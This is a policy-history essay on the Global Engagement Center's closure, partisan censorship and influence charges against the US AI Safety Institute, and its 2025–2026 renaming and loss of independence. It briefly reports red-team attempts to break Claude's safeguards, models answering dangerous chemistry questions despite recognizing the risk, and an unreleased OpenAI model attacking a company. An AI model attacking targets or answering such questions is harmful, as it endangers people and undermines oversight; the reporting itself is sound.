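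The center's supporters in Congress proposed extending it to 2031 with new safeguards. Before making grants, the secretary of state would have had to certify that the money would not go to groups engaged in partisan activity or unconstitutional censorship of Americans. The requirement addressed the critics' best argument. State Department officials lobbied for an extension, but negotiators removed it from the final defense bill, as CyberScoop (2024) reported. On December 17, Tom Cole, the Republican who chaired the House Appropriations Committee, introduced a stopgap spending bill with a one-year extension. The House did not take up that bill, and the one Congress passed on December 21 omitted the extension. The center closed two days later.

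Democrats held the Senate and the presidency at the time, so a bill to abolish the center would almost certainly have failed. But the center was already due to expire, so its opponents only had to keep an extension out of two large bills that Congress needed to pass for other reasons. To save it, supporters would have had to hold up the annual defense bill or the funding of the whole government over an office of about 125 people.

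A permanent law would have kept the center open past that December, but perhaps not for long. Trump returned to office four weeks later, and his administration made deep cuts to CISA even though the law establishing that agency has no expiration date. Still, the administration would have had to keep the center open in some form or ask Congress to repeal the center's law.

### The successor office and the settlement

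The State Department moved some of the center's staff and work into a new office for countering "foreign information manipulation and interference". The New Civil Liberties Alliance (2025), which represented the media companies, accused the Biden administration of sidestepping Congress's decision. The accusation is fair as political criticism, but Congress had only let the center's authority expire, without prohibiting the work.

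The new office had no statute of its own and lasted less than four months. On April 16, 2025, the department put all of the office's roughly 40 employees on paid leave. ASIS International, a security industry association, cited press reports that Darren Beattie, the political appointee in charge, organized the firings and had gained access to staff members' email to look for evidence that conservatives had been censored. In an article for The Federalist, which was still suing the department, Secretary of State Marco Rubio wrote that he closed the office because the department had been complicit in censoring Americans and he wanted to stop this from happening again. Brian Mast, who had succeeded McCaul as committee chairman, called the center "an un-American assault on free speech" in a House Foreign Affairs Committee statement (2025).

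According to the New Civil Liberties Alliance's *Prompted by NCLA's Suit, State Dep't Comes Clean and Ends Scheme* (2025), Beattie told The Daily Wire in September 2025 that the department was dismantling what remained of the center.

The lawsuit ended in April 2026 with a consent decree. The department agreed not to use technology to knowingly "suppress, censor, demonetize, or downgrade" Americans' protected speech, according to Bloomberg Law's *Daily Wire, Trump State Department Resolve Censorship Claims* (2026). The decree runs until January 31, 2036, and requires the department to send the media companies a yearly letter confirming its compliance. It still allows tools and partnerships directed at foreign threats, which covers much of the center's purpose.

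The court never ruled on whether the center had violated the First Amendment, as DiResta (2026) points out in *What the Murthy v. Missouri and Daily Wire Consent Decrees Do—and Don’t—Establish*, though the Justice Department said the settlement was "righting the historic wrong" of the Biden years. DiResta, who was herself accused of censorship, argues that the government by then "wanted to lose", and Rubio had indeed publicly accepted the plaintiffs' central claim a year before the settlement. A future administration that wanted to rebuild the center would have to answer to the companies that had sued it.

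### The center on the five measures

Neither the center nor its successor still exists. The staff fell from about 125 to 40 and then to none, and the center had few permanent employees to begin with because it relied on contractors. The State Department has also removed from its website an agreement on countering foreign disinformation that about two dozen countries had backed. Other agencies had their own counter-disinformation programs in 2021, some with much larger budgets, so part of the work may continue elsewhere.

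The center could publish under its own name, but it answered to an under secretary of state and had no legal independence from the department. Its best asset in 2016 was acceptance by both parties. Some of that acceptance lasted until the end, since a Republican chairman put the one-year extension into a spending bill. But by then the center needed active support from both parties, and many House Republicans had come to see it as a censor.

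## The charges made against AI safety bodies in the United States

On December 18, 2024, five days before the Global Engagement Center closed, the House Judiciary Committee published *Censorship's Next Frontier*, which accused the Biden administration of trying to control AI to suppress speech. The committee's chairman, Jim Jordan, had led the House inquiries into the Election Integrity Partnership (EIP). By then Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, had spent months arguing that federal AI safety work included left-wing social policy, that donors and AI companies were steering it from inside the government, and that foreign organizations were shaping it.

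The complaint about donors has the best evidence and draws least on the election cases. The censorship charge came largely from people who had already made the same charge over elections, and it applies much less well to the AI Safety Institute than it did to CISA.

### Censorship

Representative Harriet Hageman, a Wyoming Republican on the subcommittee that wrote the December report, quotes from it in *Reining in the censorship industrial complex in the age of AI* (2026). The subcommittee said that officials had pressed companies to "advance equity" and to "mitigate the production of harmful and biased outputs", and that the companies had "raced to comply", even letting the government inspect new models before release. The inspections were presumably those covered by the agreements that the institute signed with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. The institute did get access, which testers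 could use to check whether a model would help someone make nerve agents or whether it expressed unwelcome opinions, but the passages Hageman quotes contain no evidence that they tested for opinions.

In March 2025 Jordan sent letters to 16 companies asking for five years of communications about the "moderation, deletion, suppression, restriction, or reduced circulation" of anything that went into or came out of an AI system. Engadget's *House GOP subpoenas tech companies over AI 'censorship pressure' from Biden administration* called the letters subpoenas, but letters cannot compel an answer. The Benton Institute's *Chairman Jordan Seeks Documents About Biden-Harris Censorship Pressure on Artificial Intelligence Companies* describes them as letters. The recipients included Anthropic and OpenAI, but also Adobe and Nvidia, which run no speech platforms. The committee has subpoenaed AI companies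 on a different matter. In March 2026 Jordan reminded ten companies, including OpenAI and xAI, that the committee's subpoenas covered their dealings with foreign censors, according to the House Judiciary Committee's *Chairman Jordan Probes EU Bureaucrats Hiding Efforts to Censor American Speech*.

The same month as Jordan's letters, the conservative legal group Alliance Defending Freedom announced a public records request for the institute's documents containing words such as "misinformation", "disinformation" and "bias" (*ADF asks Commerce Dept if Biden admin pressured AI developers*, 2025). It also requested messages between NIST, the standards agency that housed the institute, and a consortium of 280 companies, universities and other outside members. The legal group's senior vice president, Ryan Bangert, told the Daily Signal that he wanted to know what steps "this very elite group" would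 propose to limit Americans' access to information (Allen, *Did Biden Admin Use AI to Censor Speech?*, 2025). Bangert assumed that the group had proposed some. A records request is a fair way to find out whether it had, but the request is not evidence of censorship.

In June 2026 Hageman introduced a bill that would let Americans sue federal employees who "coerce, compel, direct, induce, or encourage" an AI company to suppress output because of its viewpoint. The announcement, *Rep. Hageman Introduces Bill to Hold Federal Employees Accountable for AI Censorship* (2026), does not name the institute. Both the announcement and Hageman's article the next month rely on the December 2024 report. Neither cites anything from the 16 companies' files, which Jordan had requested more than a year earlier. If the companies had handed over a message in which an official asked them to suppress a political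 opinion, Hageman would surely have quoted it. But they may not have answered fully, so the lack of such a quotation is only modest evidence that no such message exists.

### What the documents and tests covered

Cruz made the most detailed case in *The Mechanics of Government Censorship*, a Senate Commerce Committee report from September 2025. Most of the report is about CISA. In the last few pages, Cruz argues that the Biden administration had begun to build a similar apparatus for AI, and asks Congress to stop the US center from "curtailing speech in the name of addressing so-called harms".

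The critics' main evidence is a guide to the risks of generative AI that NIST published in July 2024. Cruz's committee quotes its passages on hateful content, bias, obscene material and "information integrity". The last of these refers partly to AI making it easier to spread content that "may not distinguish fact from opinion or fiction". These are four of the guide's 12 risks, which also include help with chemical and biological weapons, loss of privacy and hacking. The critics have a point about the wording, because nobody can say precisely when a text fails to distinguish fact from opinion. DHS had run into the same problem when it proposed to act only on "clear, objective facts". But the guide is advice, and companies faced no penalty for ignoring it.

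The committee replies that the guide "was not merely guidance", because the institute had set up a testing program called ARIA and the administration had "required" companies to take part. Both reasons are doubtful. NIST launched ARIA in its own name, outside the institute, to study how AI systems behave when ordinary people use them. The committee's evidence for "required" is a set of announcements of voluntary pledges and agreements. NIST's plan for the ARIA pilot, which the committee cites in a footnote, had chatbots plan meals, suggest travel routes and discuss television series without giving away the plot.

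The closest link to speech in the institute's own papers is their definition of red-teaming, a deliberate search for a system's flaws. Biden's executive order on AI defined the term to include finding "harmful or discriminatory outputs", and the institute copied that phrase into its January 2025 draft guidelines on the misuse of powerful models. A red team using this definition could in principle grade a model's opinions, but the institute's published tests did not do so. In late 2024, with its British counterpart, it tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 for skill in biology, cyberattacks and software development, and it also tried to break through Claude's safeguards against misuse. MeriTalk reported that the institute's original mission included detecting AI-made images and text, which comes nearer to speech, though the aim was to establish where content came from.

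So none of the institute's published testing of models concerned political speech. Outsiders can't see the unpublished tests, but the tasks the Trump administration gave the center in June 2025 suggest that these tests don't concern political speech either. A hearing paper by the Republican-led House Science Committee (2026) lists cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as the national security risks the center should evaluate. Cruz asked for limits on the center's speech work three months after it received those instructions.

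Cruz's committee concludes that it "may have been only a matter of time" before the administration used federal programs to censor AI, though it stops short of claiming that the institute censored anyone. Its evidence for this prediction is what happened at CISA, which Congress created unanimously for cybersecurity and which was passing voters' posts to Twitter two years later. That is a reasonable worry about any young agency with a loose mandate. Some of the committee's other evidence is much weaker. Under a heading about plans to "Censor AI", it discusses two memos in which the DHS general counsel set up a group of lawyers to coordinate advice on new technology, and complains that the memos do not mention the First Amendment.

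The best example of someone close to AI policy proposing controls on model output comes from RAND, a research organization that helped draft Biden's order. In April 2024, two RAND researchers suggested that the government could set basic requirements for how AI platforms moderate content, such as filters on what users type and what the model answers. Cruz quoted the proposal in a September 2024 letter (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024) and wrote that the people shaping AI rules were "the very same ones who helped the administration censor Americans' social media posts". As evidence against RAND, he cited two DHS contracts for research on false information. Paying for research on false information is different from censoring it, as the EIP's defenders also argued, and the institute did not adopt the RAND proposal.

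The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, makes a more careful version of the censorship argument that does not assume bad intentions. In 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft AI bill under which the US center would license private auditors of the largest AI developers and write voluntary standards for labeling AI content. Cato worries that buyers, courts and business partners may come to expect compliance with a voluntary standard. A developer facing audits, and fines of up to $1 million per violation per day for some false statements, might then block much lawful speech to be safe. Cato proposes standards that take no account of viewpoint and cover only a short list of catastrophic harms. An institute that tests for chemical weapons could accept that limit without giving up much.

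Cato aims its sharpest criticism at the Trump administration. In June 2026 the administration put export controls on Anthropic's newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, without a public explanation, and Anthropic blocked all users from accessing them. If AI output is speech, as Cato and Hageman both hold, this restricted speech more than anything the critics have documented from the Biden years.

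Democrats have begun to make a similar argument. At a Senate hearing on jawboning that Cruz held, Jacky Rosen of Nevada said the practice was "bad in all its instances" and accused Brendan Carr, Trump's chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, of it. According to Broadband Breakfast's *‘Jawboning’ Debate Resumes over Big Tech and Government Power*, Ed Markey of Massachusetts dismissed the Republican complaints as "fake censorship conspiracies" and pointed to Trump's threats to prosecute Mark Zuckerberg. In June 2026 Cruz and Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, introduced the *JAWBONE Act* (2026), a Senate bill that would let people sue over jawboning. The objection to jawboning now has backers in both parties, and it does not depend on whether the AI Safety Institute ever did it.

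### Bias, equity and the July 2024 markup

On July 31, 2024, the Senate Commerce Committee met to amend and vote on a bill that would have written the institute into law. In his opening statement, *Congress Should Not Allow a Big Govt-Big Tech Takeover of AI*, Cruz mocked the idea of a new bureaucracy to stop AI from "spreading disinformation, promoting bias, accelerating climate change" and wiping out humanity. MeriTalk reported that he told colleagues the bill would give a permanent legal basis to a "radical" institute controlled by the president's political staff and large technology companies.

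The committee rejected several amendments Cruz offered to weaken Biden's executive order, but it adopted at least one of his other proposals, which would limit what federal agencies may tell AI developers. MeriTalk described it as barring guidance that one race or sex is inherently superior or that the United States is fundamentally racist or sexist. Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy, quoted broader language that would also forbid agencies to say that AI systems should be "designed in an equitable way" or that developers should "conduct disparate impact or equity assessments". Transformer reported that several of Cruz's amendments were adopted.

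The two descriptions would have quite different effects. Few people would object to a ban on telling companies that one race is superior. But a disparate impact assessment checks whether a system, such as one that sorts job applications, rejects members of one group much more often than others. Engineers can run this check without any view on whether the country is racist, and an employer may need the result for legal reasons.

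The charge still has some factual basis. NIST's guide warns of "historical, societal, and systemic biases". A federal task force planning shared computing power for researchers wrote in 2023 that the operator should advance "diversity, equity, inclusion, and accessibility" in every part of the project. These were priorities of one party, and a Republican could reasonably object to finding them in technical standards. But the evidence comes mostly from NIST and the National Science Foundation, and hardly any comes from the institute's tests. Cruz treated them as one program because the same executive order was behind all of them.

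Maria Cantwell, the Democrat who chaired the committee, and Todd Young, an Indiana Republican who wrote the bill with her, replied that its standards would be voluntary. The committee approved the bill by voice vote, and two other Republicans, Marsha Blackburn and Roger Wicker, also sponsored it. The argument about social policy had not yet made the institute a partisan issue in the Senate, although the Republican platform adopted that month promised to repeal Biden's order for imposing "Radical Leftwing ideas".

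Cruz's position allowed for some of the institute's work. He told the committee that cybersecurity weaknesses were among the risks "we can guard against now", and the institute later tested for cyberattack skills. His claim that the gravest dangers were "all theoretical" is harder to defend since an unreleased OpenAI model attacked a company in 2026.

Critics later used the argument about social policy against other targets. In 2025 Cruz opened an inquiry into the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit that had helped shape a Texas AI bill. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Investigates AI Nonprofit for Potential Misuse of Taxpayer Funds* combines the complaints about speech and diversity programs with questions about federal grants, much as critics of the university election centers had done.

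### Donors, fellows and large AI companies

The first complaint about outside influence was bipartisan. In December 2023 Republican and Democratic leaders of the House Science Committee wrote to NIST about its plans to fund AI safety research, including an expected award to RAND. *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank* reports that they told the agency to hold such work to the "same rigorous guidelines" as other federally funded research. NIST answered that it was "exploring options for a competitive process". In the same article, an anonymous AI policy professional complained that RAND was taking money from both Open Philanthropy and the government. Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025, is the largest funder of work on AI risk. The foundation is funded by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna.

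The lawmakers' request was modest, and people can support it without believing in a conspiracy. If a new institute chooses its research partners without open competition, people will assume it favored its friends.

A few months later the dispute reached the institute's staff. In March 2024 VentureBeat reported that some NIST employees were threatening to resign over the expected appointment of the researcher Paul Christiano. They objected to his ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good and whose members often rank AI among the gravest dangers. The report relied on anonymous sources, so it is hard to say how many employees objected. The Commerce Department appointed Christiano in April to lead the institute's safety work.

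Christiano had run a team at OpenAI and been a trustee of the body that helps choose Anthropic's board. According to Anthropic's page about the trust, he stepped down to take the government job. The institute would soon be testing both companies' models. A bank examiner with similar ties would have a conflict of interest, and the usual remedies are to disclose the ties and keep the examiner out of decisions about former employers. The practical defense is that in 2024 most of the people who knew how to test the most advanced models had learned it at the companies that built them or with grants from the same few donors, so an institute that ruled them all out would have had trouble doing its job.

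In July 2024 Cruz wrote to four federal bodies, including the Commerce Department, about who pays fellows brought in under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries* (2024). The act lets universities and nonprofits lend employees to the government and, in some cases, go on paying them. In his letter to the commerce secretary, on the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) website, Cruz points out that agencies need not report these loans to the federal personnel office. That is a real gap, and he was right to request a list of names, duties and agreements.

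Cruz's conclusion goes further than his evidence. Citing the New York Post, he wrote that Moskovitz was paying fellows at the National Security Council, the Defense Department and the Commerce Department, and that "in effect" large AI companies were therefore steering policy from the inside. But Moskovitz is a donor and an investor, and his foundation's fellows are not employees of an AI company. The letter also calls Christiano the head of the institute, though Elizabeth Kelly was its director. In the September letter, Cruz told RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, that Matheny sat on Anthropic's trust, but Matheny had left it nine months earlier, according to Anthropic's page.

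Later reporting gave more detail about the funding. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (April 2026) reported that Matheny, then a White House official, brought in Ben Buchanan from a Georgetown University center that Matheny had founded. Open Philanthropy gave the center $97 million between 2019 and 2021 and supplied nearly all its funding. Moskovitz was a major investor in Anthropic's first funding round in 2021, and by 2025 his stake was worth about $500 million. That year he moved it to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict.

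The documents weaken one part of the story. Georgetown paid Buchanan's salary and the government reimbursed the university every month, so the donor was not paying a White House adviser. Buchanan says he followed every ethics rule and answered only to the president and senior White House staff, and he notes that Trump has used the same law to hire AI experts. The newspaper adds that donors often support people who already agree with them. Matheny and Buchanan were also doing this work, mostly on limits to chip exports, before the institute existed.

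In *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, the same newspaper examined the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which trains technology fellows and places them in government. Open Philanthropy gave Horizon its first $2.9 million. Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, said it was "a conflict of interest" for such fellows to work on rules that matter to their funders. Horizon replied that it takes no policy positions and that host offices direct the fellows' work. It had placed nine fellows with Republicans in Congress and six with Democrats. Those placements weaken the claim that the network is an arm of the Democratic Party, though Moskovitz's 2016 pledge of $20 million to help defeat Trump makes that claim easier to make. Stretton's objection would apply whichever party the fellows worked for.

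Cruz's larger claim was regulatory capture, the idea that companies welcome regulation because they can afford to comply and smaller rivals cannot. He could point out that OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft endorsed the bill to make the institute permanent. Big companies do gain something from a government tester, since a federal test is good publicity and may help them argue against stricter state laws. But this kind of capture requires a rule that burdens newcomers, and the institute had no rules to enforce. Its first agreements put extra scrutiny on two of the market leaders. The theory fits a licensing system much better, and it would be a serious objection to a law that made small developers pay for audits.

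Of the four charges, this one would remain a valid concern without the partisan attacks. The institute depended on a narrow group of experts with shared funders, and the public could not easily see who they were. Publishing each fellow's salary source and past employers would answer much of the complaint without changing any of the institute's tests.

### Foreign influence

Two weeks after Trump's election, Cruz asked Attorney General Merrick Garland to investigate whether European groups were lobbying on AI without registering as foreign agents. *Senator Urges DOJ to Investigate Foreign Influence Over U.S. AI Policy* (Capeloto, 2024) dates the request to November 21, 2024. The Foreign Agents Registration Act requires people who do political work in the United States for a foreign principal, such as a foreign government or organization, to register with the Justice Department. Cruz's main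 example was the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British nonprofit.

Most of the facts in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz Calls Out Potentially Illegal Foreign Influence on U.S. AI Policy* are specific and public. The centre was co-hosting a conference in San Francisco with Britain's institute that week. It belonged to the American institute's consortium, and the American draft guidelines on misuse cited its work several times. Its staff had met policymakers in Washington and sent comments to federal agencies. Cruz also complained, reasonably, that the administration had not given Congress the testing agreement that the two governments had signed in April.

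None of this is evidence that a foreign government directed the centre's work. Cruz argues that the centre is itself the foreign principal and its American branch "merely a shell", which is a legal question about registration. The charge that would matter to the public is that Britain or the European Union was covertly writing American rules, but the letter's only support for it is contacts that the participants had made no effort to hide. The letter also conflates Britain with the EU. Cruz again relies heavily on the charge of censorship, warning that copying Europe would import its "censorship capabilities" and citing the EU's action against X. But the centre is in Britain, which left the EU in 2020 and whose institute has no power over what anyone posts.

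On July 21, 2026, six House Republicans led by Lance Gooden of Texas sent the Justice Department another letter about foreign influence on AI. The letter, from Rep. Gooden's office (2026), is about opposition to data centers and to export controls on American technology, and the foreign power in question is China. It is not a follow-up to Cruz's letter and does not mention the AI safety institutes. The members cite Chinese and Russian state media, a June OpenAI report on influence operations linked to China, and a network of left-wing nonprofits around Neville Roy Singham, a businessman living in China. They ask whether any group active on these subjects should have registered as a foreign agent.

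OpenAI's report supports the underlying concern with more than guesswork, though the letter presents most of its evidence as questions for investigators. Safety institutes still have reason to watch this line of attack, because the letter covers "AI-related advocacy" in general, and many of the people who want stricter AI testing also want fewer data centers. Both support for export controls and opposition to them have drawn suspicion. The Washington Examiner treated support as a sign of Open Philanthropy's influence, while Gooden and his colleagues treat opposition as a possible sign of Beijing's.

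## The US government's AI testing center, 2023–2026

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick repeated the critics' charge of censorship when he renamed the AI Safety Institute in June 2025, but the institute's work continued almost unchanged. It had worse troubles in 2026, though the censorship charge played little part in the decisions behind them. It went through two directors in four months, had to stop publishing many of its test results, and came under closer White House supervision.

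### Founding and a change of president

The Commerce Department set up the institute inside NIST in November 2023, days after President Biden signed his executive order on AI. Congress passed no law establishing it, so a later commerce secretary could rename or close it without congressional approval. In 2024, under its director, Elizabeth Kelly, it worked like a standards agency, publishing drafts and inviting comments. SIIA (2024), a trade association of nearly 400 information companies, was one of the groups that commented on its draft guidelines on misuse.

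Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office, January 20, 2025. The testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI survived because they also rested on the companies' voluntary promises, which did not depend on who was president. In February the institute announced another agreement, with Scale AI, to design evaluations together.

The institute still had reason to worry. The administration had left it out of an AI summit in Paris that winter, and in late May Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) reported that the institute would be renamed within days. An early draft of the press release gave the renamed body largely the same duties. At an awards ceremony two days before that report, Lutnick had spoken warmly about testing. He said companies wanted somewhere to ask "Is this a safe model?" and that the government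 would check models without regulating them, according to ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

Lutnick announced the change a week later. The institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), losing "safety" from its name. Lutnick said that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security", but neither "censorship" nor "regulations" describes the institute's published work. It isn't clear who dropped "safety", or why, but his statement made Representative Jim Jordan's complaint part of the government's official reason for the change.

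### What changed in the work

The center stayed inside NIST, as NIST (2025) reported that month. It remained the industry's main contact in the government and continued to write voluntary guidance and test models under voluntary agreements. FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* described its main role as "more or less the same". In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, MacKenzie wrote for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation that the center's survival reflected bipartisan support. That was a generous reading, since the secretary had accused the institute's founders of censorship that week, but MacKenzie was right that the core of the work had survived.

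The clearest changes concerned other countries. Under Biden the institute had signed a testing agreement with Britain. Under the new instructions, the center was to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments" and examine adversaries' AI systems for hidden backdoors and "malign foreign influence". Testing for foreign influence could mean grading a model's political output, which would be closer to the critics' idea of censorship than anything the institute had published under Biden.

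In September 2025 the center published an evaluation that found "shortcomings and risks" in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and on May 1, 2026 it published an evaluation of DeepSeek's V4 Pro. According to NIST, the center also produced papers on the statistics of AI testing and on monitoring models after release, and it agreed to help the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for other agencies, evaluate AI systems during procurement.

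The agreement with Scale AI is the best example of work that continued. It grew out of the company's dealings with the new institute under Biden. The two announced the partnership a few weeks after Trump revoked the founding order, and Scale published the first result in October 2026, after the institute had been renamed twice. The result is a set of 600 chemistry questions with both harmless and harmful uses. Scale's Max Fenkell told FedScoop that the government had chosen the subject. Scale tried the questions on about 30 leading models, which on average answered about half correctly. Even when a model recognized that a question might be dangerous, it usually answered anyway. Officials of either party could use that finding, and the test does not involve anyone's opinions.

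### Two directors in four months

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, to lead the center. The White House removed Burns after four days, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. According to MeriTalk, the Washington Post reported that the White House did so once it realized Burns had worked for Anthropic.

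The department gave a blander account, saying it had selected somebody else while Burns was still going through the hiring process. Mitchell (2026) reported this in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* for the conservative Daily Signal. An official thanked Burns for being willing to serve and gave no further reason.

At the time the administration was in open conflict with Anthropic. The company had refused to let the Pentagon use its models without restrictions, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had declared it a supply chain risk to national security. (The National Security Agency (NSA) was reportedly using Anthropic's Mythos Preview model all the same.)

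It was reasonable to object that Burns would have been judging a recent employer's models along with those of its rivals. Critics had raised much the same problem about Paul Christiano, a former Anthropic trustee. But the department did not cite a conflict of interest, and Christiano was still the center's head of AI safety in July. The cases differ, since Christiano had not been an Anthropic employee and did not run the center. Still, if the administration had been mainly worried about conflicts, it would probably have said so and kept Burns out of decisions about Anthropic.

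The new choice, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. In April, a Commerce spokesman called Fall "the next Director". When Fall resigned in July, a Commerce official said the appointment had always been meant to be temporary, according to Axios' *Trump AI security agency head resigns*. That may be true, but the department had given no public sign of it. Arvind Raman, who had been sworn in as director of NIST on June 30, took over as the center's acting director. The department expected to name a permanent director within weeks but had not done so by early November.

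### The order of June 2 and the halt to publication

In May the Commerce Department removed from its website, without explanation, a section on the center's agreements to test models from Google, Microsoft and xAI. Two people familiar with the center told Transformer in July that it was still examining advanced models as it always had. But the public could no longer read the government's description of what each company had agreed to.

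On June 2 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security". It directed the Treasury secretary and the heads of the NSA and CISA to build a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at hacking. The same agencies would decide which models were powerful enough to be "covered frontier models", and the NSA's director would decide when to share results with developers and researchers. The center's instructions limit it to leading unclassified evaluations, so the order put the most sensitive testing under other agencies.

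A week later The Wall Street Journal reported that the White House was reining in the center as national security concerns grew. The administration had told the center to stop publishing its findings on advanced models.

The best-documented objection came from a Republican senator, Budd of North Carolina. In a letter of June 26, Budd (2026) asked the administration to let the center publish again "to the extent possible". He praised the center's staff as a trusted resource for American companies and argued that open results help outside researchers. He gave most weight to China, pointing out that the center's reports on DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models. He also welcomed the NSA's role and wanted it to work with the center.

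Budd's case was careful, and the administration could accept it without admitting a mistake. It was also limited, because it left out the main reason for having a public tester, which is that the public should know what American models can do in the wrong hands.

The center published again within a month. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) appeared on July 17, nine days after the center finished the work. It reported that the Chinese model was about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, then seven months old, and that the Chinese model's safeguards allowed it to help develop cyberattacks. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) followed on July 23. The center and the British institute had jointly tested Kimi K3, another Chinese model. Both reports were the kind of evaluation that Budd had singled out, but the letter may have played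 no part, since the administration had its own reasons to publicize the faults of Chinese products.

In August, members of Congress were still asking why the center had stopped making its safety reports public. The Associated Press overstated the change in November when it reported that the center had "stopped publishing its research". Besides the two July assessments, the center had issued guidance with the NSA and CISA in October on preparing for incidents involving advanced AI (NSA, 2026). On November 24 it published draft advice on measuring uplift, meaning how much a model adds to what a person could do alone. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invites comments on the draft until February 22, 2027.

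So the center can still publish methods, guidance and evaluations of Chinese models. It seems to have stopped publishing evaluations of American ones, like those it published in late 2024 of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. Readers can still learn a little about American models from the July reports, which use them for comparison.

### A small part in the decisions on Anthropic and OpenAI

The administration imposed the June export controls on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models and delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. The center's job was to judge how dangerous models are, but it played only a minor part in these decisions.

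Lutnick signed the letter imposing the controls on Anthropic, so the decision formally came from the department that houses the center. Fall received a briefing on what the technology could do, and the center's staff seem to have tested it days before Anthropic took it offline. But Transformer attributes the outcome to a struggle among people with access to the president, including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles, and former AI adviser David Sacks. When the White House first responded to Mythos, Politico named seven officials in the discussions, but not Fall. The following Monday, Fall held technical meetings with Anthropic.

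Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* describes the same contest. Amazon took its concerns about the safety of Anthropic's models to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who does not oversee AI testing. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, thought the Treasury had become too involved, while Bessent's allies thought Cairncross had been too slow. Cairncross was also holding technical meetings in Washington, so at least two offices appear to have been doing the center's job.

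OpenAI's published safety document for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses that the British institute found and none that the American center found. This is limited evidence, since the center might have reported its findings privately or in classified form. Transformer also has a stake in the subject, because it favors a stronger center and its main funder is Coefficient Giving, the foundation whose influence on AI policy Republicans have attacked. But Axios and Politico describe a similar group of decision-makers, and neither gives the center a major role.

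### A third name and the White House

The center was next renamed because Trump began calling artificial intelligence "super intelligence" in the autumn and agencies changed their vocabulary to match. NIST's general page on AI, *Super intelligence* (2017), had its new title by the end of September 2026. The NSA's AI Security Center became the Super Intelligence Security Center, and CAISI became CAISSI. The task list in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* still matches the work the center was given in 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI".

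In early October, after meeting the heads of the largest AI companies, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, 2026). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, is one of its four leaders and the administration's AI czar. The force is meant to coordinate federal AI policy but has no statutory authority (Stan, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*, 2026), so, like the center, it exists at the president's pleasure.

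On October 12 The Information reported that the administration planned to move three senior officials from the center to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, who directs the Office of Science and Technology Policy. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed the story without comment from the White House or the Commerce Department, which Reuters could not immediately reach. A White House official told The Information that coordination problems with Commerce had shown that the center's leaders needed to be closer to where the administration makes its AI decisions. A senior Commerce official said that six months earlier Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to co-manage the center. The invitation would have come in April, the month the White House removed Burns, and would explain why Budd wrote to those two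 men in June and only sent Lutnick a copy.

In November, the Associated Press described the center as reporting informally to a White House office. Some critics feared that this arrangement could let the administration alter or mute the center's findings to suit the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists hoped for nonpartisan or bipartisan experts in such posts. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money, ABC News reported.

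The hopeful reading has some merit. In June, the people who decided what would happen to Anthropic's models were mostly in the White House and the Treasury, and the center's test results reached them late or not at all. A tester that took part in their meetings might do more good than one that publishes careful reports from NIST. The center's independence was also limited from the start, because it answered to a cabinet member through NIST.

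But if Lutnick's invitation took effect in April, the center had already spent six months under some White House supervision. During that time it had to stop publishing tests of American models, lost two directors and had little say over Mythos. More White House supervision seems unlikely to bring it influence. The informality is also a problem, because nobody outside can find out who may change a report before it goes to the president. If the reporting line were written down, Congress could at least ask for the document.

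The White House has been reluctant to release documents on AI testing. Protect Democracy, which had also criticized the disinformation board, sued for records on the administration's voluntary framework for testing models and reached an agreement with the government in September. The national cyber director's office, one of the two offices to which the center's three officials would report, then declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

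### Reconciling the budget figures

Congress appropriates $10 million a year for the center, which is the figure the Associated Press reports. Transformer's figure of about $15 million for 2026 also includes half of a $10 million loan spread over two years from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for improving government technology.

The same difference explains why the Associated Press puts the British institute's budget at about eight times the center's, while Transformer puts it at almost six times. Both comparisons imply that Britain spends between $80 million and $90 million on its institute.

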